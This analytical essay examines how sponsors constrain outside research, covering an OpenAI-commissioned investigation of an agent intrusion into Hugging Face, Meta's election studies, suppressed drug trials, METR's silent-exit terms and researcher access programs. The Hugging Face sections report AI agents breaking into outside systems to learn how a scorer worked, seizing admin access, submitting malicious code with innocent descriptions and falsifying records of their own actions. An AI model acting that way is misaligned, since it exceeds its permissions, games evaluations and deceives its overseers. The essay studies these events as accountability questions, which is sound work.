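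There are defensible reasons for a narrow scope. Three people could not have audited a whole company in six days, and OpenAI had separate advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its account of the intrusion. But a small team with broader authority could have chosen for itself which lead to pursue in its limited time.

### Where the dates began and ended

OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, the internal software store that agents used as their message board, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date. Whether agents had gained such access before 26 June was out of scope.

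In practice, nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own timeline starts earlier and ends later. It runs from 12 May, when an agent left a note for others during training, to 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers.

The cut-off also weakened some conclusions about events inside the agreed period. The investigators wanted to know whether agents had deleted or altered messages on the board, and they saw only failed attempts. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained powers that would probably have made tampering fairly easy. The investigators had no transcripts from that last week to check, so they called significant tampering unlikely but did not rule it out.

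They had the same problem with the agents' attempts to rewrite their own past records. They were fairly confident that no agent had succeeded by 13 July, but could not say what happened afterwards. A date range suited to describing one attack can therefore be too short to establish whether the evidence about that attack is intact.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the final day, a full copy of the board with 1.2 million entries.

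OpenAI had assembled the combined set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but a poor way to learn how many agents took part or how the attack developed, because it would miss any agent that helped in ways the search terms didn't cover.

In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. Two days later they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to proceed without it if they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying the full request would take substantial extra time. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask how it had built the existing datasets and to continue their analysis.

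On this second visit they tested how complete the set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

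In their next draft, on 7 August, the investigators said they might be missing important events because they had data on only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI sent its comments and invited them back to analyse a more complete dataset.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It selected them with a simple search for the message board's name, similar to what the investigators had proposed. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and thought they had found the responsible agent for six of the others. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the dataset contained only a little over 90% of that activity because individual transcripts had gaps.

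The additional data changed the findings considerably:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The order of events, the large joint projects, and tampering with some records |

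The investigators first thought that a term that kept appearing in the messages meant a stage of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it usually referred to an agent that had organized much of the work. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, and eventually found this in at least 96 transcripts. A report based on the first two visits would have missed the falsification, even though concealment was one of the seven questions.

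OpenAI deserves credit for providing the larger dataset and for checking the investigators' estimate with a bigger sample of its own. But it had first chosen to proceed without the broader data, and changed course after receiving a draft with evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing. The right to publish limitations probably gave the investigators some leverage. Many outside researchers never get the full population to sample from, so they could not have calculated how much data they lacked.

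### OpenAI's tools and OpenAI's offices

Even with the right transcripts, the three investigators could not have read them, because many ran to several million tokens each. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI over the six days.

OpenAI also set how fast the investigators could work. It allowed 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third, after they asked for more. If an average transcript had five million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The investigators ran twelve separate searches over the full set for different kinds of behaviour. At the first limit, those searches alone might have taken most of a two-day visit.

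OpenAI's safety filters also interfered with analysis of the hacking transcripts until the company provided a version of the model without them.

Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol had its own risks because it was one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also found ordinary mistakes, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data.

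It is unclear whether OpenAI would have let the researchers use another company's model. A second model would have been a useful check. Sending these transcripts to a competitor would have raised a confidentiality problem, but a model running entirely on OpenAI's machines might have avoided it.

Time affected the result more directly, because the investigators could not read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks. They could revise the text after leaving, but some experiments from earlier visits were never repeated on the full data. More credits could not have solved this, because the computer analysis had already produced well over a thousand pages and people still had to decide which of it to believe.

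### Thirty excerpts

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' account of their findings, except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, for example, citing intellectual property.

OpenAI also limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts, again citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100. The investigators chose which thirty to keep and paraphrased some of the others, marking every paraphrase with curly brackets. They left out at least one excerpt because they were unsure what it meant and thought a paraphrase would look more precise than it was.

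This limit matters because several of the seven questions were about motives. An agent's reasoning is often abbreviated and strange, and careful readers may understand it differently. When the investigators paraphrase it, the public gets only their reading, though the curly brackets show where they have done so.

OpenAI received six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August and responded with four rounds of feedback. The feedback included redactions and comments that led the investigators to make corrections and edit the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators did not publish the earlier drafts, so readers cannot compare the versions to see which findings became more or less prominent. METR had made at least part of such a comparison possible with its two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6.

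The investigators shared drafts with OpenAI but did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published. OpenAI used the outside work to inform that report, which the investigators had no mandate to verify.

The investigators stated at the top of their report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is valuable, but it concerns information they had and could not print. It does not show what they would have concluded from the training data or the week after 13 July.

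### How independent it was

OpenAI called the work an "independent investigation" when it published its own findings. Critics objected to the label because they thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow, and some pointed out that OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. One critic wanted AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they learned that the agents' cooperation had started before the period they could study.

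The investigators were open about most of these limits. Greenblatt's public summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) repeated the list of excluded topics. He and his colleagues still called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and argued that bringing in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. They acknowledged that concern about discouraging future invitations had affected some decisions about the text, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

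There is good evidence that the outside investigators did more than repeat OpenAI's account, even though OpenAI could comment on their report's emphasis. In July, OpenAI said that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The investigators' report concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's August post also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, but still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver.

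Withdrawing would also have left the public with only the company's report, without the analysis of 1,300 transcripts. The argument for withdrawal is stronger if readers take the outside report as approval of OpenAI's whole response, and the word "independent" encourages that reading. The investigators had nearly complete data on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and tested its completeness themselves, so their main findings about that period deserve a good deal of trust. They had no comparable basis for judging why OpenAI's training produced such agents or whether its fixes would work.

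### Meta's 2020 election studies

Outside researchers can have much stronger rights over the text and still depend on the company for every earlier stage of the research. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to study the political effects of Facebook and Instagram with a group of outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics.

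The academics registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so neither side could quietly change the analysis after seeing the results. The lead academic authors had the final say over the text. Meta could not block a paper over its findings, but it could object to protect users' privacy or meet its legal obligations.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Meta election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and design | Agreed list, with everything else excluded | Academics had the final say, but relied on Meta to explain what was possible |
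| Data | OpenAI selected and supplied it, later using a method close to the investigators' proposal | Meta held the raw data and its staff processed it |
| Conditions under study | A past incident, within dates OpenAI set | Live platforms that Meta could change during the experiment |
| Final text | Investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Lead academic authors, subject to privacy and legal limits |

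Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said the arrangement should not be a model for future collaborations. In his view, the academics were independent because Meta had allowed them to be. Meta's staff understood the company's data and systems far better than the outsiders did, so they could influence which studies seemed feasible and which came first. Even academics with full control over the research questions could not ask about a dataset they had not been told about.

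A dispute over one of the papers shows how much control of the platform can matter. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months around the election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Many people took this as evidence that Meta's algorithm does little to polarize users.

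In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the election to reduce misinformation. They estimated that these changes cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. For part of the experiment, the "usual" algorithm was therefore showing users less misinformation than it normally would. The project's researchers replied that they had already warned in their paper that the results might differ with another algorithm or at another time.

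Guess and colleagues assigned users at random, so the comparison is sound for the two feeds that people saw in late 2020. We can infer less from it about the algorithm Meta used before the emergency changes or after it withdrew them. Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election gave it another reason to make them. But Meta could alter one of the feeds being compared while the experiment was running, and the academics' control over the final text gave them no way to prevent that.

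## Withholding, delay and silent exit

The Hugging Face investigators and the academics who studied Facebook could not examine everything they wanted to, but they published what they found. Other findings appear years late or never. A sponsor can stop a paper most simply by refusing consent, if the contract requires it. A sponsor without that right can get a similar effect by raising repeated objections, since careful researchers want to answer criticism before they publish. It can also end the study early, withhold the last of the data or threaten to sue. If nobody outside knows about the study, the sponsor can withdraw without anyone noticing that a paper is missing.

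Drug companies used several of these methods in two disputes with researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Synthroid, a synthetic thyroid hormone, once dominated a US market worth $600 million a year, partly because its manufacturer claimed that rival products were not equivalent. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong of UCSF to prove that claim. Dong had published a letter favouring Synthroid in 1986, and both sides expected the new results to favour it again. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, used letters and memos to reconstruct what happened next.

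Dong signed the contract in May 1988. Under its terms, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". She assumed the clause was routine, but the University of California banned such clauses. It allowed sponsors at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 if they needed to file a patent. But until 1993 it did not generally require a central check of these contracts, and nobody caught the clause.

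Dong's team gave patients with an underactive thyroid four products in random order, each for at least six weeks. Two were brands, including Synthroid, and two were generics. The main investigators did not know which product a patient was taking. By the end of 1990 they had found all four equivalent. They later calculated that replacing Synthroid with the others might save $356 million a year.

Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed faults, including failure to follow procedures the protocol had never required. It also criticised statistical methods it had agreed to. Boots complained to the university's chancellor and all the vice chancellors, but two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. When the university asked for specific allegations about research ethics that it could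 investigate, Boots did not respond.

Dong and her colleagues changed the manuscript many times to accommodate Boots, then decided to publish anyway. JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Twelve days before publication, Dong withdrew it because of "impending legal action". University lawyers had reassured her that such contracts had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer told her that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. The university knew that Boots might soon sell its drug business and feared large damages. BASF bought the business in March for $1.4 billion. The paper's senior author claimed that the company had twice threatened to sue if Synthroid sales suffered, which the company denied.

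Rennie put the delay at about seven years, although the paper was published in April 1997, about six years and four months after the trial ended. The consent clause directly accounts for only the last 27 months. Boots's objections took up much of the earlier time. A comment period with no end date can therefore delay publication as long as a veto can, though Boots's comments probably carried more weight because it could also veto publication.

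Dong could not publish her data, but in July 1995 the company's employees published their own analysis of her results, which reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her team. The lead author was an associate editor of the journal. That month the company, by then part of BASF's subsidiary Knoll, wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about how to compare thyroid products properly. It claimed to know of no adequate study published "or even conducted", and dismissed the work behind Dong's paper as worthless. The FDA later concluded that Dong's study had the design the company had called necessary, and that Knoll had not disclosed the study's results.

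The secrecy also made it harder for Dong's peers to help her. Members of the American Thyroid Association debated a motion to ask Knoll to allow publication, but they could not discuss the merits of a paper they had not seen, and the motion narrowly failed. The senior author stayed away from the meeting, partly because the contract forbade him to talk about the study.

The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and later that month Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published the text it had set in type two years earlier, with its content unchanged. Knoll apologised for the delay but still rejected the paper's conclusions.

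Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, had earlier told the Wall Street Journal, "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." Rennie conceded that the study was not perfect. An important hormone measure matched on average between products but differed in individual patients, which might matter to someone switching products. Rennie's journal had accepted the paper, so he was not neutral, but the university's investigations and the FDA's letter support his account. A company that believes a study is flawed can publish its criticism alongside the paper, as Knoll eventually did.

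### The Remune trial

James Kahn, an AIDS researcher at UCSF, was in a better position when his sponsor opposed his paper. In September 1995 he had agreed to lead a trial of Remune, a product made from an inactivated form of HIV. Its developer, the Immune Response Corporation, hoped it would prompt patients' immune systems to slow the disease. UCSF (2000) reported that the trial enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 US medical centres and that half of them received a placebo. In May 1999 an independent data-monitoring board found no benefit and little chance that one would emerge. The study's leaders agreed and stopped the trial five months early.

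Stopping a trial for that reason was not improper. The dispute began in January 2000, when the company told the researchers that it would withhold the final data and have its own consultant analyse them. According to UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), this broke the study protocol, which assigned the analysis to the researchers. When they objected, the company offered them the data in exchange for a veto over publications.

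The researchers refused and wrote their paper from the data they still had from the monitoring board's last analysis, which they estimated to include 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression. On 4 July 2000 they gave the company a draft, and on 8 August it replied with comments. On 23 August they returned a revised version that adopted some of the comments. On 1 September the company began arbitration to block publication. JAMA published the paper on 1 November, about 18 months after the trial had stopped.

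The company demanded between $7 million and $10 million from Kahn and the university. The law firm Wiggin and Dana, in *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001), described this as a claim that UCSF had violated its confidentiality obligations. According to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*, the company also argued that all the trial's investigators should have had a chance to review and agree on the manuscript. That was reasonable for a trial at 77 sites, but Kahn's team had repeatedly asked the company for the investigators' names and addresses so that it could send them the draft, and UCSF reported that the company refused.

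The scientific disagreement concerned 250 patients who had given blood samples more often than the others. The company said that Remune had reduced the amount of virus in this group and complained that the researchers had left out this result. *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access* (Morton, 2000), a news story in *Science*, reported that the company had tried to block publication unless the paper included this analysis. Kahn replied that the paper did cover the group. With the method chosen before the trial, his team had found no significant difference. He said the company had picked its time points after seeing the data.

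Most of these details come from UCSF, which was a party to the dispute. But another trade report, BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news*, also describes the JAMA paper as reporting no significant difference in that group. Kahn's objection to the company's method is also strong, because anyone free to choose time points afterwards will often find some at which a useless drug appears to work.

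UCSF supported Kahn much more firmly than it had supported Dong. It filed a counterclaim, arguing that its agreements with the company gave it the right to publish and that the company had wrongfully withheld the final data. BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001) reported that the company had withdrawn its demand for money by September 2001. Kahn also had most of the data, and a right to publish would have been much less useful to him if the company had held all of it.

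The company's shares fell 23% on the day the paper appeared, cutting its market value by $39.4 million. Investors were reacting to the legal dispute as well as the trial result, so the fall can't be attributed to the finding alone. But it suggests why a company might accept the expense and bad publicity of a legal fight, whereas few researchers could afford to lose even a $7 million claim.

Without the final data, the researchers could not fully report adverse reactions or how patients had responded while taking different HIV medicines. For 18 months, the main public account of the trial was a company press release that, according to Kahn, claimed an antiviral effect. He said some patients could have moved to trials of other drugs if they had known this one had failed.

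Nancy Olivieri faced a harder choice because she feared that patients might be in danger. In 1995 she had published an optimistic article about deferiprone, an oral drug that removes excess iron from the body. She had also signed a confidentiality agreement with its manufacturer, Apotex. As her trials continued, she found more iron in patients' livers even though they were taking the drug as directed. She broke the agreement and presented her results at a scientific meeting, despite Apotex's attempt to stop her. When Rennie contacted her for his 1997 editorial, she followed her lawyer's advice and would not speak to him.

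These cases became public because the researchers fought back. A survey of 2,100 life science academics, which JAMA published alongside Dong's paper, suggests that quieter delays were fairly common. Rennie reports that 410 of them had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and that 28% of those, or about 5% of the whole sample, had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. It is unclear how often a sponsor was responsible.

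### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

Counting the studies that disappear without a dispute requires a list of all the studies that took place. The FDA has such a list for new drugs, because companies must register every trial they intend to use to support an application for approval, specify its methods in advance and report its results to the agency. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for each trial in the medical literature and asked the companies about any they could not find.

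The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug had beaten the placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. It judged 24 negative, and Turner's team classed the other 12 as questionable. But of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 appeared positive.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. These trials were larger, with 13,747 patients in total.

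| Trials, by the FDA's verdict | Number | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs, not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The 11 older trials in the fourth column were published in journals, but nine of the articles omitted the disappointing main outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result on another measure. A ban on blocking publication would not have prevented this.

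All this made the older drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness as the average difference between drug and placebo, divided by how much patients' scores varied. The figure was 0.31 in the FDA's complete data and 0.41 in the journals. The journal figure was higher for all 12 drugs.

The 2008 study could not determine whether the companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. It shows that publication depended heavily on results, but it doesn't show how much of this came from contracts or from companies' decisions.

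Reporting was better for the newer drugs. Among trials that did not succeed, the share published accurately rose from 11% to 47%. (The 2022 paper counts 4 of 37 such trials for the older drugs, while the 2008 paper counts 3 of 36.) The difference between the journals and the FDA also halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The researchers attributed much of the improvement to policy changes such as compulsory trial registration, but thought that bad publicity might have produced a good deal of it anyway.

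With only four newer drugs in the sample, one company's publication practices can change the overall result. Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of that drug, two successful and five unsuccessful. Only the two successful trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who searched the literature would have found no failures. Turner and colleagues found no such gap for the two newest drugs.

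### Silent exit from METR's pilot

In the pilot behind METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, an AI company could keep even its participation secret. By contrast, a drug company can keep a failed trial out of the journals, but the FDA will still know about it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information such as how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about the industry.

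No company had a right to approve that public report. Each received a courtesy draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This arrangement gave METR more independence than its earlier agreements had.

The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR called this "a subjective judgment call". It acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not marked these cuts. Readers therefore can't assume that a passage without a redaction note had nothing removed.

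The other term, silent exit, let a company leave for any reason until it approved the use of some of its non-public information, and the public would not learn that it had taken part. METR wrote the private reports before that approval, so a company could read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

Silent exit matters more for a report on a whole industry than for a report on one model. The company with the worst findings has the most to gain by leaving, and if it left, the average of the remaining companies would make the industry look better than it is. The four named companies evidently stayed. Nothing suggests that a fifth joined and left, but under the terms, readers would not have been told if one had.

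METR has admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decision to offer silent exit. A more principled defence is that a company that leaves has still read a private report about its weaknesses and can fix them. Without the option, the company might have refused to take part, and then neither it nor METR would have learned anything.

### What silence tells a reader

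Whether a company gains by hiding a bad result depends on what readers conclude when they see no result. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the classic finding from economics, which Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, that a sender who can prove any true claim ends up disclosing everything.

Suppose a model receives a safety score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and everyone knows that the company has the score. A company with a 5 publishes it. Readers then assume that a silent company has a score from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so companies with a 3 or a 4 do better by publishing too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 also publishes. Only a company with a 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its score from that.

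This reasoning fails if the company may not have a score at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without harming the business. In his model, a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news. Readers can't assume that every silent manager is hiding bad news, because some have nothing to report. Knoll came close to pretending it had no news when it told the FDA in a letter that it knew of no adequate study.

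The same idea applies to AI evaluations. In a hypothetical case, companies test 100 models, and the tests identify without error the 40 that have a serious problem. The companies publish the 60 good results and withhold the 40 bad ones. If everyone knows that all 100 models were tested, they can infer that every model without a published result has a problem, so the companies gain nothing by withholding.

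Now suppose that companies test only half of the models, chosen at random, and that nobody outside knows which. The 50 tested models include 30 good ones and 20 with a problem. The public sees 30 good reports and 70 models with no report. Those 70 consist of:

- 20 models with a problem that a test found and the company hid
- 20 models with a problem that nobody tested for
- 30 good models that nobody tested

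So 40 of the 70 silent models have a problem, or 57%, compared with an estimate of 40% for any model before testing. A company that knows its model has a serious problem can therefore stay silent. A careful reader can't tell that model from the untested ones and will put the chance of a problem at only 57%.

In general, if *p* is the share of models with a problem and *q* is the share that companies test, the probability of a problem given silence is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). With *p* at 40%, more testing makes silence more revealing, but some cover remains until testing is almost universal:

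| Share of models tested | Probability of a serious problem if no report appears |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that readers know both shares and understand that companies hide bad results. A reader who thinks silence means nothing would still put the chance of a problem at 40%. The calculation also assumes that nobody leaks a result and that whether a model is tested doesn't depend on its quality. If companies avoid testing models they suspect are bad, silence is stronger evidence of a problem. For example, if the 50 tested models included only 10 of the 40 bad ones, 60 models would have no published result, and 40 of them (67%) would have a problem.

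Companies don't always publish good results either. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites earlier work in which the cost of disclosure leads some senders to stay silent. An AI company might hold back a clean report because it contains trade secrets. If companies withheld a fifth of their good reports, silence after a known test would mean a 77% chance of a problem instead of certainty. If companies instead published every clean report, but tests missed a fifth of the problems and never raised a false alarm, silence after a known test would prove a problem, but about 12% of the models with published clean reports would have one too.

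The antidepressant trials allow a rough check. Of the 23 older trials that were never published, 22 had not given a positive result. So a doctor who knew of a trial but could find no paper would have been right 96% of the time to assume that the drug had not clearly succeeded. Most doctors had no list of the trials that had been run. However, the model doesn't account for the 11 trials that were published with results that looked better than they were, so readers can't always trust a published good result either.

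Announcing tests in advance helps because readers can then see which models were tested but have no published report. Suppose the same 100 models and 50 tests, but each company names the model before the test begins. The public again sees 30 good reports. It also sees 20 models with an announced test and no report, and can conclude that all 20 have a problem. For the 50 models with no announced test, the probability of a problem goes back to 40%. Companies that hadn't tested a model would benefit, since readers would no longer suspect them of hiding a result.

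The announcement has to come before anyone knows the result. If companies announce only the tests that went well, readers are back at 57%. The announcement also has to set a deadline for publishing the results. Otherwise a company can keep claiming that the report is under review, much as Boots kept finding new faults in Dong's draft. OpenAI did most of this in the Hugging Face case by announcing, before the investigators had analysed the data, that METR and Redwood would publish their findings. If no report had followed, people would have known to ask why.

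The strongest argument against advance announcements is that companies might agree to fewer tests. If they allowed 20 random tests instead of 50, the public would see 12 good reports instead of 30, but could identify 8 models with a problem instead of none. Only 8 companies would receive a private warning, compared with 20 under silent exit. Which arrangement is safer depends on how many companies fix a problem that nobody else knows about, and secrecy makes that hard to find out. Companies might also volunteer only the models they were sure of, and then the public would learn less than in this example.

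METR's choice was defensible for a first attempt with reluctant companies. It becomes harder to defend if the exercise is repeated regularly, and METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Because METR named four participants in the first round, readers will have reason to ask about any of them that is missing from the second. But they could not tell whether a missing company had declined the invitation or had left after reading its private report.

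## Dependence on credits, access and renewed invitations

METR said it offered silent exit partly because it needs good relations with AI companies. The same need can affect researchers whose contracts let them publish whatever they like. They may want more credits, early access to the next model or an invitation to investigate the next incident, all of which the provider can refuse. Knowing this, they might soften a criticism. If they publish it at full strength, the company might not contact them again, which would change who does the research even though the company never edited the text.

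### What the access programmes offer

Most outsiders who get help from an AI company apply through a form and receive a small amount. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in credits for the company's public models. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and the credits expire after 12 months and cannot be extended or renewed. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the programme is open to people at universities and other research organizations, and to nonprofits that do research.

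This is a small fraction of the roughly $400,000 in credits that the Hugging Face investigators used in six days. But it may be a doctoral student's whole computing budget, and OpenAI particularly wants to support early-stage researchers with few resources, who are also the least able to pay the list price if OpenAI turns them down.

Each company decides which projects to support. Anthropic offers free credits for "AI safety and alignment topics we consider high priority", according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program*. OpenAI lists areas with sample questions but welcomes proposals on other questions. Google lets faculty, staff and doctoral students apply for Gemini credits and higher usage limits, and awards them at its own discretion. A company is entitled to choose what it subsidises, but if it has little interest in a question, perhaps because the answer could only embarrass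 it, researchers have to find the money elsewhere.

OpenAI, at least, does not interfere with the text of papers from its small programmes. It asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy, in which it welcomes research on weaknesses and safety problems in its models and makes advance notice of a paper optional.

OpenAI kept more control when it offered safety researchers unreleased models. Under its *Early Access Terms* (2024), researchers could use the models only for safety research, and OpenAI could change, interrupt or cancel the service. It could also read their prompts and the models' answers to enforce the terms. OpenAI could therefore learn what a researcher was looking for, and whether the tests were succeeding, before there was a draft to review.

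A newer programme is much larger. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that selected researchers would get free use of the company's most advanced models through 2027, and that each could invite four collaborators. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme of model access, training and hands-on support for scientific work. Most recipients will probably use the models for their own science and never write about OpenAI. Those who study the company will know that their free access ends after 2027 and that OpenAI will decide what follows.

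Fellowships can create a stronger tie because they may lead to a job. Anthropic (2025) offered its 2026 fellows a weekly stipend, money for computing and mentors from its own staff for four months. Fellows mostly use public models and outside infrastructure, and they aim to produce a public output such as a paper. Anthropic reported that over 80% of an earlier group had produced papers and around 40% had later joined the company. Many fellows are therefore writing for a possible employer, with one of its employees as their mentor.

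Google's Research Scholar Program attaches fewer conditions. It gives universities up to $60,000 as an unrestricted gift to support an early-career professor. Google can't use the gift to control a paper, though the professor may still hope for a second gift.

### Account bans and the proposed safe harbour

Researchers who pay for their own access also depend on the company, because it can close their accounts. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures. Testing whether those measures work requires trying to bypass them, so a good-faith safety test can look like a violation.

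The film artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from films. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney banned him after he posted his first results. He opened two more accounts to continue the work, and Midjourney banned those too.

The motive for a ban can be hard to establish. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who collected political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed, and the two lost their access. Facebook said they were gathering data in ways that broke its privacy rules. Edelson said the ban came hours after she and McCoy had told the company that they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook had objected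 to the extension long before that, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. To provide it, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or it could give reasons for suspensions and offer a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

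Longpre and colleagues also argued that access programmes are not enough because they have too little money, represent too few communities and are not independent of the companies' interests. A company that picks all its own critics may leave out those it least wants to hear from.

One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by letting an outside body vet people in advance and by protecting only those who report their findings responsibly. The company would also keep its usual safeguards against everyone else. But it would have to accept that someone else could decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, which may be why legal promises have been easier to obtain than account protection.

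OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope unclear. Cohere, another AI company, allowed stress-testing of its models if researchers appropriately disclosed any flaws they found.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It concluded that many of the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption would not have removed them.

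A year after the first proposal, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It included a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect those who report them, and a shared channel for passing reports to every affected developer. The shared channel matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models. It would also make a researcher less dependent on one company's response, since others would know about the flaw.

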